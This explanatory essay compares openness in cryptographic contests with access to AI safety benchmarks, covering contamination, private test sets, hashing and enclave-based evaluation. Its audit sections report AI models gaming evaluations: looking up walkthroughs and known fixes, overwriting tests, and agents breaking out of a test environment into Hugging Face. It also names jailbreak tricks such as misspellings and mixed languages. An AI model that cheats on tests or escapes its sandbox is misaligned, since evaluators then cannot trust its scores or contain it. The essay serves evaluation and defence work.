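Nobody could check this result by recovering a key. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Several members of the review group received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Anthropic also published proofs of 132 main statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People still have to judge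 whether the Lean statements match the claims in the papers.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, since nothing else would make it more trustworthy. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, also thought the research was very significant but objected to how Anthropic handled the release. Rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption had spread for days before the release. Kobeissi asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A benchmark's owners could face the same problem if news of a serious fault spread before they said which scores it affected.

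MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the review group and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards. They also recommended building systems so that a weakened algorithm can be replaced quickly. The group asked NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied mathematics, even if they were less efficient.

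### Whether HAWK shows the process working

Anthropic describes the attack on HAWK as cryptography research "working as intended", and *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* takes the same view. A public contest exposed a weak design before anyone depended on it. The critics had a full specification and a challenge key to attack, and the designers conceded within a day of publication. Ducas was content that HAWK had led people to test a new idea seriously.

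Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, is more sceptical of contests in general, although he helped to organise one, CAESAR. He counts DES as the product of the first cryptographic contest, and its key was short enough for attackers to exploit. For AES, published assessments wrongly claimed that a common way of programming the cipher would not leak the key through small differences in running time. Such leaks still cause security problems. The SHA-3 contest required a level of strength that Bernstein considers useless, which made the winner slower and delayed its adoption. He regards that delay as a security failure if people used something weaker in the meantime.

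The problem with DES and SHA-3 was in what the standard required, and the problem with AES was an assumption about how people would program it. In none of these cases had reviewers missed a clever attack. A contest focuses attackers on the candidates, so they have less reason to question the organisers' requirements. Reviewers of a safety benchmark could make the same mistake if its owners asked them only to look for wrong labels, and not to check whether the score supported the claim.

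Bernstein also objects that when an algorithm fails, cryptographers tend to blame it and keep using the process that chose it. But he doesn't call contests a bad idea, and says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without one. This is his impression, and he knows of no study that has measured the difference.

The HAWK case gives little reason to stop worrying that contests have too few reviewers. Van Gent thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing, yet experts did not find it in two rounds of review. Cryptography Engineering similarly says that too few people have analysed the problems underlying public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Ducas says that a human reached similar results later the same week, so people might have found the attack without AI, though this is weaker evidence if that person had already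 seen Anthropic's result.

The timing was also partly luck. NIST advanced HAWK in May, and the attack became public less than eleven weeks later. If the attack had taken as long to appear as the one on SIKE, HAWK might have been close to becoming a standard, and withdrawing it would have been much harder.

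## How published benchmark content reaches AI models

Public review puts more of a benchmark's items and answers into circulation, and a model that has seen them can score well without the ability the benchmark tests. Items and answers are more like a cipher's key, which has to stay secret, than its full design, which can be published with little harm. The attack on HAWK, by contrast, revealed a weakness that HAWK already had.

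### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by the remedy each defeats: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired. Two of their examples come from clinical genetics, where developers might use published case reports to write benchmark questions that describe a patient and ask which gene causes the disease.

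In direct contamination, the items themselves are in the model's training data, usually because a developer collected a web page that contained them. Developers can search their data for matching text and remove it, but this misses reworded or translated items. Angulo and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who brought a fairly small model up to GPT-4's level by training it on reworded test items. Withholding the items from the public prevents direct contamination for as long as they stay withheld.

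Derivative contamination occurs when a model has trained on the sources behind a benchmark's items, even if the items themselves never leaked. If the items are based on published case reports, for example, the model can recall which gene each report named. Withholding the items doesn't prevent this, because the reports were public before anyone wrote the benchmark. Benchmark writers can reduce the problem by writing items whose answers aren't stated in any single document.

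Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data includes later events that reveal the answer to a test item. An item might give only the evidence available in 2020 and ask the model to predict a gene that researchers identified in 2023. A model trained in 2025 has the discovery in its training data and can recall the answer instead of predicting it. Controlling the source documents doesn't prevent this, because none of the documents from 2020 contains the answer. The remedy is to ask only about matters that were still unresolved when the model's training ended.

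Even new items on unresolved questions can be affected by distributional contamination, in which the model has trained on so many items of the same pattern that it can skip the intended reasoning. Models that score highly on newly written maths word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. An evaluator can check for this by making such changes and reporting the scores on the original and changed versions.

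Acquired contamination happens during the test. The model finds the answer in a file that someone left in the test environment, looks it up on the web, or breaks out of the environment to get it. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, and neither does writing new items, since a model with web access can find them as soon as they are online. Evaluators can clean the environment, cut off the network and read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. Isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026 when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

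Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set closes only the direct route. This is slightly too strict, because a model also can't look up a private benchmark that isn't online. But it can still find the case report behind an item, and the benchmark's developers can't promise that every later tester will use a clean environment. Acquired contamination depends on the particular run, so only the people who ran the test can report it.

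Prior exposure to benchmark content undermines some claims about a model but not others. A model that learned dangerous facts from public documents knows those facts, so its score is accurate if the safety benchmark tests for that knowledge. But after such exposure, developers can't rely on the same items to show whether the model can work out something new.

### What published reports disclose

Angulo and colleagues also checked how often reports mention these problems. They assembled 41 documents: 20 benchmark papers, 12 system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) and nine third-party reports. Two coders from outside the team took one evaluation from each document and recorded whether the document fully reported, only mentioned or left out each of eight items, including controls for each of the five types. Three documents were unsuitable, so the results cover 38.

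Only 5% of the documents fully reported a control for direct contamination, 8% for temporal, 8% for distributional, and none for derivative. Of the 21 documents where the model could have accessed anything outside itself, one (5%) fully reported a control for acquired contamination.

The two coders often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, their median agreement across the eight questions was 0.21 and their highest was 0.35. One coder later recoded five documents and matched their own earlier codes at 0.84, so carelessness doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The two lowest values were both zero, partly because nearly every document left out the controls for derivative and distributional contamination, and the statistic is unreliable when almost all the codes are the same.

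The coders genuinely disagreed about acquired contamination. Ten of the 18 remaining disputes were over whether the question applied to the document at all. An author of the paper settled the disputed codes, and Angulo and colleagues calculate that other rulings could have put the figure for acquired contamination anywhere from 0% to 45%. The finding that no document covered all five types is more reliable, because no document would get full marks on derivative contamination under either coder's codes.

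### How review adds to the problem

A reviewer who finds a wrong answer in a benchmark's answer key has to explain the right one to convince readers. Suppose reviewers of a 500-item test of dangerous knowledge find 25 wrong answers and publish corrections with worked solutions. Those 25 items now have the clearest public explanations of any in the benchmark. Developers collect the report with other web pages as training data, and models with search tools can find it during a test. If later models get all 25 right for that reason, their scores rise by up to five points and they look more dangerous than they are.

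The evidence that material published by reviewers reaches AI models is indirect. The Cybench benchmark, which developers use to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, takes its hacking challenges from competitions for people. Competitors and organisers posted walkthroughs after the competitions, as reviewers would post their findings, and models have since found and used those walkthroughs during testing.

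In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested AI search agents on three public question sets, then limited the search to pages from before each set's release. Scores barely changed on one set, whose questions the agents could mostly answer without searching, but fell on the other two. Pages published after release were therefore probably helping on those two, although some may have been plain copies of the benchmark. The true effect could be larger, because date filters let some later pages through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked the filters on two other search engines and found that pages from after the cutoff gave away the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

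Reviewers also expose private items when they paste them into a commercial chatbot, because this sends the items to the company that trains the model. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues (2024) that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in this way.

Some findings keep their value after publication. If a reviewer shows that a scorer counts every reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, a model could learn to game the scorer by training on the report, but the owners can fix the scorer, and that training then gives the model no advantage. Criticism of what a benchmark is said to measure also remains valid. A benchmark made up of single messages can't measure how a model behaves over ten messages, even if models have trained on the criticism.

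Publishing a repaired item makes it less useful for testing models trained afterward, and it may be worth less than an item that nobody ever discussed. The benchmark's owners can still use the corrected answer to rescore replies saved from earlier tests, because those models could not have seen it. Correcting the answer key also removes a way to detect whether a model has seen it. A capable model that keeps giving the key's wrong answers has probably seen the key, unless anybody would make the same mistakes.

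### Learning to refuse the known prompts

The prompts in a refusal benchmark are enough to cause contamination even if the answer key is kept secret, because the right response to a harmful prompt is nearly always to refuse.

A developer can pair each published prompt with a refusal and train a model on the pairs. The model may learn not to help with burglary, in which case it is safer and its higher score is justified. Or it may learn to react to particular wording, so that it refuses to explain how to get into a neighbour's flat while he is out, but answers when a user says the neighbour is away until Sunday and asks about his balcony door. Both models get full marks on the released prompts. Developers can train on these prompts without intending to cheat, since published prompts are an obvious source of safety training data.

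MLCommons warns against such training, but the direct evidence that it has misled anyone is weak. The closest test is *SDEval*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), who suspected that models had trained on the public datasets used to build many safety benchmarks. They took an existing safety benchmark for models that handle images and text, then reworded the text, added spelling mistakes, mixed several languages in one sentence, edited the pictures and used known tricks for getting past refusals. All 17 models behaved less safely on the altered items. On a measure of unsafe answers, Claude 4 Sonnet got about two points worse and InternVL-3-78B about nine.

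Memorised prompts would produce this pattern, but so would harder prompts. Spelling mistakes and mixed languages are well-known ways to get past a model's safety training, and would probably work even on a model that had never seen the benchmark. A more convincing experiment would train two copies of one model, only one of them on the released prompts, and test both on new prompts of the same difficulty.

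### Models that look up the answers

Acquired contamination is easier to study because the evidence is in transcripts the tester already has. Han and colleagues call one form of it search-time contamination, in which a search agent finds the benchmark while looking for an answer. They ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that tests ability, not safety. For about 3% of the questions, an agent retrieved a copy of the dataset with answers from Hugging Face. In one case, the agent dropped its own calculation in favour of the answer it had found.

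When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This lowered scores on the whole benchmark by half a point or less, but the leading models are sometimes only a point or two apart. The problem varied between products, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues attributed this to how those agents' search tools handled the site.

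Older benchmarks leak more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face, using six sets of medical questions. Their main agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which dates from 2022, but for only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, from 2025. They estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4%, and most on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of those 149, which could add two points at most. The rest would have to come from less explicit leaks, such as the article a question was based on, or from differences in difficulty between the questions they compared.

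The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, searched its past transcripts for cases where models looked up solutions. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench and at least 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models' ability to fix real bugs from public software.

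These percentages come from very few cases. On Cybench, CAISI found three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both OpenAI models, which implies a total of roughly 1,300 logs. On SWE-bench Verified, it found two, both by o3, which had looked up a newer version of the software that already fixed the bug. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally included in a configuration file.

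CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search in which several language models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful one. The human check removes false alarms but does not catch cases the models missed, so the figures are minimums.

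The DebugML audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, April 2026), found that the model had searched for a public walkthrough or overwritten the tests in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). This is more than ten times CAISI's 0.3%, partly because CAISI divided by all its logs, including those of failed runs. If a quarter of CAISI's runs succeeded, its figure would be 1.2% of successful runs. The DebugML figure also includes some tampering with tests, which CAISI counts separately as grader gaming.

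Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found a much higher rate. They ran 22 models once each on 23 Cybench challenges, with web search and no rule against using it to find solutions. Of the 210 successful runs, 78 involved cheating.

| Audit | Benchmark | Cases | Counted as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | SWE-bench Verified | 2 | all logs | 0.1% |
| CAISI | Cybench | 4 | all logs | 0.3% |
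| DebugML | Cybench | 16 | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Cybench, 23 challenges | 78 | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Cybench, 23 challenges | 78 | all 506 runs | 15.4% |

The rate in the last row is about 50 times CAISI's, even with the same denominator. This is partly because Kouremetis and colleagues used a broader definition. They counted any successful run in which the model had merely searched for the competition's name or looked for the answer in its own test environment, even if this didn't help. They also tested newer models and gave them search tools, whereas CAISI's models had to reach the web through general programming tools.

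A model that looks for the answer to a challenge could sometimes have solved it without cheating. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models that cheating meant automatic failure, and listed what counted as cheating, cheated successes fell from 78 to 11 and honest ones rose from 132 to 174. Total successes fell only from 210 to 185, or about five percentage points of all runs, so the models could evidently solve many of these challenges without help. Each model tried each challenge only once per set of instructions, so luck could account for some of the change.

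Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit at the coding company Cursor, examined 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bug-fixing ability. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix. After Cursor removed the software's edit history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the bugs whose fixes it had retrieved. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that one highly ranked model's score dropped by 21.48 points after researchers in Shanghai closed four kinds of leak in the same benchmark.

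Older models seem to do this less. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's comparison, so CAISI's rates, which come from models from 2025 and earlier, are a poor guide to current models. Blocking particular websites only partly solves the problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a fix that blocks five GitHub addresses and warns that the fix may not be comprehensive. One agent in Cursor's audit found the hidden tests and the reference solution on a mirror page of a related benchmark.

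Inflated Cybench scores overstate a model's capabilities, which is the cautious direction for a safety assessment, but they can still mislead. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic described Cybench as "saturated" based on Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect pass rates, without checking the transcripts for cheating. In their own baseline test, the model passed 20 of the 23 challenges, 15 of them cleanly.

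### Tests for contamination

The oldest method is to look for text overlap between the benchmark and the training data. It requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. It also misses reworded items and can find overlap that doesn't affect scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used web searches and a public archive of web pages in place of the training data, and estimated that between 1% and 47% of the items in six question sets had leaked. Models scored higher on leaked items in two of the sets, ARC and HellaSwag, but leakage made little difference on MMLU.

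A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Model developers can filter out any document that contains it, and outsiders can ask a model to complete the string to check whether it trained on such a document. The blog tianpan.co (2026), a weak source, claims that an early version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reproduced the canary string of BIG-bench, a large set of ability tests. Even a confirmed case would be ambiguous, since a model can learn the string from a page that discusses it but contains no benchmark items. A model that can't produce the string may still have trained on benchmark items copied without it, such as ten items quoted in a reviewer's blog post.

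Oren and colleagues proposed a statistical test in 2023 that uses the order of a benchmark's items. If a model has never seen the benchmark's file, the released order is no more likely than any other to receive the highest probability. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its released order, then repeats the measurement for 99 random shuffles of the items. If the released order has the highest probability of the 100, there was only a one-in-100 chance of that happening without exposure. This controls false alarms much better than a canary string does, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The test also depends on the model having trained on the items in order. Corrections and flaw reports usually discuss items one at a time, so the test would tend to miss contamination from review.

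Marked test sets avoid the problem of order. Benchmark developers write two equivalent versions of each item, publish one chosen at random and keep the other private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published wordings than to the private ones over hundreds of items, it has probably trained on them. A related method, watermarking, rewrites the items with a secret bias in word choice and then checks the model for the same bias. Both methods must be applied before release, so neither works for benchmarks already in use. Further rewording can erase the mark, and a positive result doesn't show how much training on the items raised the model's score.

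Researchers can also compare a model's results on items released before and after its training data ends. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to programming and maths problems. It reports that GPT models' success varied with a problem's release date and with how often it appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues) shows that the pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions that a language model wrote and fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same documents produced very different results over time. So even if scores don't drop after the cutoff, that doesn't prove a benchmark is uncontaminated.

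All these tests can reveal contamination, but none can rule it out.

### Comparing old items with new ones

The most direct way to estimate the effect on scores is to write a twin set, new items meant to match the originals in subject and difficulty. Fan and colleagues recently wrote one, LiveBrowseComp, for BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that nine models without web access answered 11% to 44.5% of the original questions from memory, but under 2% of the new ones. With web access, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower on the new set than on the original, and their ranking changed.

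Suppose that a model gets 82% on 500 released items and 71% on 500 fresh ones. The gap is 11 points. If each item is an independent draw, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 6 to 16 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval only allows for luck in which items the authors happened to write. The fresh items might simply be harder, and no number of additional items would rule that out.

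An older model can help separate contamination from difficulty, provided that its training ended before the release and it has no web access. If it scores 60% on the released items and 58% on the fresh ones, about two points of the 11-point gap probably come from difficulty, which leaves nine for contamination. That estimate includes the uncertainty in both comparisons, which widens the interval to about 1 to 17 points if they are treated as independent. The correction is rough, because different items may be hard for an older and weaker model.

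Comparing the original set with a twin set would miss small leaks. The search-time contamination that Han and colleagues found adds half a point at most, and a gap between two sets of 500 items has to be more than five points to stand out from chance. The comparison also can't detect contamination from material that both sets share. If both are based on the same public case reports, a model that has memorised the reports does equally well on each, leaving no gap.

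## Choosing what to open and to whom

NIST could publish every AES candidate in full because a cipher's users keep only the key secret. A user whose 128-bit key leaks can instantly replace it with 16 new random bytes and keep using the same cipher. A benchmark's owners have to keep the items secret, and items cost far more to replace. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, considered more than 25 suppliers, interviewed six and hired three to supply the 24,000 English prompts in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots (Ghosh, Luger et al., *AILuminate*, 2025).

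Items are also harder to keep secret. Nobody has to show a key to an attacker, but a benchmark's owners must show every item to the model they are testing, and with a commercial model that usually exposes the items to its developer. NIST itself treats the two cases differently. The agency that publishes every candidate cipher also tests face-recognition software, and there it keeps the test data secret, often even after a test has ended, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

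### Hiding a seed instead of the items

Owners can make test items easy to replace by publishing the program that generates them and keeping only its random seed secret. *MedPhysBench* (2026), an ability benchmark for calculations in medical physics, uses a program that turns a secret 32-byte key into 1,200 test items. If those items leak, the owners pick a new key and generate a new test set.

This restores much of the analogy with ciphers. Reviewers can run such a program with their own seeds and check thousands of items for wrong answers without seeing the official items. Most faults in the program will also appear in the items that reviewers generate.

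However, developers can also generate a million items with answers and train a model on them. Items from other seeds reveal something about the official ones because they follow the same patterns, whereas with a good cipher, seeing any number of messages encrypted under other people's keys reveals nothing about yours. Training on generated items may be harmless in medical physics, since a model that has learned every calculation the program can set really can do those calculations.

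Hiding the seed of a program that generates test items works better for tests of calculation or code than for refusal benchmarks. Suppose a program combines 20 ways of asking for help, 50 kinds of building and 10 excuses into 10,000 burglary prompts. A model only has to learn to refuse that kind of sentence, and a new seed just produces more of them. The program also has to work out the right answer to each item, which it can do for a radiation dose but not for an ambiguous question about a neighbour's flat. The owners of a refusal benchmark therefore still have to decide who gets to see prompts that people wrote by hand.

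### Five ways to divide access

| What the owners open | Faults outsiders can find | What leaks | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Any fault in the items, answer key, harness or scorer | All the items and answers | Developers, not to train on them |
| A public sample, with a private test set | Faults in the sample, and roughly how common they are in the rest | The sample, and the style of the rest | The owners, to have chosen a fair sample and reported the private results honestly |
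| Private items, with vetted auditors | Auditors can find any fault, the public only gaps in the described method | Little, unless an auditor is careless | The owners and the auditors they chose |
| Public code, with private items | Bugs in the harness and scorer, but not wrong labels or repeated items | Ways to game the scorer | The owners, about the items and the answer key |
| Everything, after retirement | Any fault, but only after people have relied on the scores | Retired items, and patterns that new items may share | The owners, until the release |

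Outsiders can find the most faults when a benchmark is published in full. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2, a capability benchmark whose tasks had each received about three hours of human review. Claude Opus 4.5 read the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task and rated 15 tasks as poorly tested. The blogger judged two of these to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess three more, which leaves ten. In one task, the reference solution broke the task's own instructions, which nobody could have found without seeing the solution.

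Owners can combine these arrangements, and under any of them they can publish some parts of a benchmark with little harm. Developers gain little unfair advantage from knowing what a benchmark is supposed to measure, which risks it leaves out and how its owners define an unsafe reply. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing all of this, along with any evidence that the scores mean what the owners say they mean. They point to the SAT, an American college entrance exam, whose owners keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

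### AILuminate's public sample

AILuminate version 1.0 has a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, with 1,000 prompts per set for each of 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons now has more than 24,000 prompts for each language it supports. It describes the practice set as public, but in version 1.0 only a tenth of it was open to everyone, and people had to request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and holds further prompts in reserve.

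MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four kinds of test. The demonstration test uses the 1,200 public prompts and an open-source judge. The offline practice test uses all 12,000 practice prompts and an open-source judge, while the online practice test uses MLCommons' private judge instead. Only the official test uses the confidential prompts, and only its results may appear under the MLCommons name.

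MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, which makes the practice set much more useful to reviewers. Suppose they find faults in 36 of the 1,200 public prompts, or 3%. If the public prompts are also a random sample, the official set probably contains between about 240 and 480 faulty prompts. The reviewers couldn't say which ones, but MLCommons would know what kinds of faults to look for.

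Reviewers learn less about the scorer. AILuminate's private judge is a group of language models that classify each reply as safe or unsafe, and MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. A developer with a copy of the judge could block every reply it would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, even though harmful replies that the judge misses would still reach users. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also hides a part of the benchmark that often goes wrong. The online practice test is a partial remedy if MLCommons shows users the verdict on each reply, because they can then look for mistakes without learning how the judge works.

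MLCommons could have been more open about the definitions behind AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it held no public comment period on the standard that defines which replies are unsafe. NIST took comments on how to choose the AES before it invited entries, and MLCommons could have done something similar without exposing any prompts.

Private prompts also become less useful over time. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts when they stop distinguishing between models, and says the methods for doing so should be open even if the prompts are not. It cites BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks partly on how long they are likely to stay useful. The median longevity score for 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, while MLCommons's own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. MLCommons has an interest in that comparison, but a gap this large suggests that few benchmark owners plan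 for replacement.

### A benchmark that only auditors can inspect

MLCommons has opened much less of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which it published in October 2026. It disguised 264 harmful prompts from AILuminate's practice set using 12 known jailbreak techniques, then sent the plain and disguised versions to eight open-weight models. It left one technique out of the results because its judge couldn't handle the replies. Across the other 11, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

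The report gives the scoring rules, the judge's measured error rates, an overall grade for each model, and averages across the models for each hazard and each broad type of attack. MLCommons withholds the names of the specific attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the judge's components. It reserves the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

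The main reason for this secrecy is dual use, since a prompt that exposes a model's weakness also lets someone exploit it. The danger is greater with open-weight models because the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For weapons capable of mass casualties, where lack of knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all models.

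Secrecy offers limited protection here, because all the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and a determined attacker could find them elsewhere. By withholding them, MLCommons denies attackers a tested collection of prompts that work, which would save them time. That seems a sufficient reason to keep the exact prompts private, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the techniques.

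MLCommons also wants to stop developers from training models on the attacks. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request is harmful. Publishing the attacks would make it easier to train a model to do this.

### What outsiders cannot check

The usual objection to private benchmarks is that readers have to take the results on trust. Outsiders can see that two of the figures published in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* don't fit together, but they can't find out why. When MLCommons compared its judge with human reviewers, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, even a model that never gave an unsafe reply would have appeared to do so 37.9% of the time in the main test, yet the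 average under attack was only 18.65%.

The judge therefore probably flagged far fewer safe replies in the main test than in the comparison, perhaps because its replies were easier to classify. If so, the published error rates are little help in judging the accuracy of the 18.65% figure. Anyone with the replies could check the figure by labeling a few hundred of them by hand.

Outsiders can't discover some other faults because the attacks are secret. For example, one attack used the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to help write its prompts, and a version of the same model was among the eight that MLCommons tested. This may have made the model look more vulnerable than it is. MLCommons' rules forbid such an overlap, but its team noticed only after running the tests. MLCommons disclosed the mistake and calculated that it couldn't have changed the model's grade.

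Readers also have to trust that the owners are impartial. Two of the eight models are Google's, and one of the report's many authors is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that this affected the results. Truong and colleagues describe a more serious conflict of interest at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on private test sets. If its test items resemble the data it sells, its customers' models have an advantage that outsiders can't measure.

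Auditors can answer this objection only if they are independent of the owners and free to publish what they find. A review by a member organisation is better than none, but it is a much weaker check than NIST's contests, in which rivals could attack every candidate and publish the results.

### Sealing a private set with a hash

The owners of a test set can keep it private while it is in use and later prove that they did not change it after seeing the scores. Before testing any model, they put the items, answer key and scoring rules in one file, compute its hash and publish the hash. When they retire the test set, they publish the file, and anyone can check that it has the same hash.

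If the owners changed even one label in the meantime, the two fingerprints will almost certainly differ. A match therefore shows that the owners didn't drop the prompts on which a favoured model failed.

The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the score. *MedPhysBench* uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to make one fingerprint of the numbers and other details that define its test items. It needs separate fingerprints for the software package that words the items and grades the answers.

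Owners can also compute a separate fingerprint for each item, which lets them reveal a few items early and keep the rest sealed. They should add a long random string to each item first. Otherwise, someone who guessed an item's wording could confirm the guess by comparing fingerprints.

If the owners chose which items to reveal, they could pick the good ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way around this that uses NIST's randomness beacon, a public source of random numbers. The owners publish a statement S, which could contain all the fingerprints, and wait for the beacon to issue a new random value R. The selection then follows from

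seed = hash(S followed by R)

The owners couldn't have predicted R when they published S, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they revealed the right items. If an auditor picks the sample privately instead, other people can't check the choice.

A small sample can reveal a lot. Suppose 5% of a 12,000-item private set has faults that a careful reader would recognise. The chance that a random sample of 60 items includes at least one of them is

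1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%, and the owners give up only one item in 200.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the items were good, or that the owners kept them from a favoured developer. *MemStrata* (2026), which publishes hashes for its own tests of AI memory, warns that the hashes don't stop a dishonest reporter from inventing a run, using known answers or choosing favourable results. Owners could also seal ten test sets and later open the one that gave the results they wanted. To rule that out, they have to announce before testing which sealed set they will use.

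### Testing a model without showing its developer the items

A sealed test set can still leak when its owners run it on a commercial model. MLCommons avoided this problem in its jailbreak benchmark by testing only open-weight models, which let it control what happened to the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that might extend this protection to closed models.

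The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory and sign a fingerprint of the running software. Google and the evaluation institute AVERI each checked the fingerprint before sending anything. Google then supplied one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI supplied AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's replies.

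Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), says that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Trask and colleagues more cautiously say that this protection assumes the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Here the cloud provider was Google itself, and its services also signed and verified the enclave's report of what software was running. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement.

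The pilot therefore made it harder for Google to see the prompts, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. A more independent version would run on another company's cloud. Even then, an enclave would keep the items secret but would not help outsiders find faults in them.

### Sharing solutions and transcripts

Reference solutions are among the most useful materials to give reviewers, but also among the most damaging to leak. CAISI found that its automated reviewers were better at spotting cheating when they had each task's intended solution. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing solutions only on request or protecting them from web scrapers. Sharing on request also gives developers a list of who has the solutions, which helps if they later suspect a leak.

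*BetterBench* (2024) suggests a weaker safeguard: encrypt the test files and publish the key. Anyone can then read them, but a program that copies web pages in bulk will usually collect only scrambled text. Ordinary compression is not enough, because some of these programs unpack files automatically. Encryption with a published key won't stop a developer who wants the answers, and an AI agent with web access might decrypt the files during a test.

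Transcripts pose a similar problem, since they show both the items and the model's attempts to solve them. CAISI suggests publishing them for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. The owners of SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark, host the logs of models listed on its public leaderboard. When people discovered that models could find fixes in the software's edit history, outsiders could use the logs to assess how much this had affected the rankings.

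### PeerBench and release after retirement

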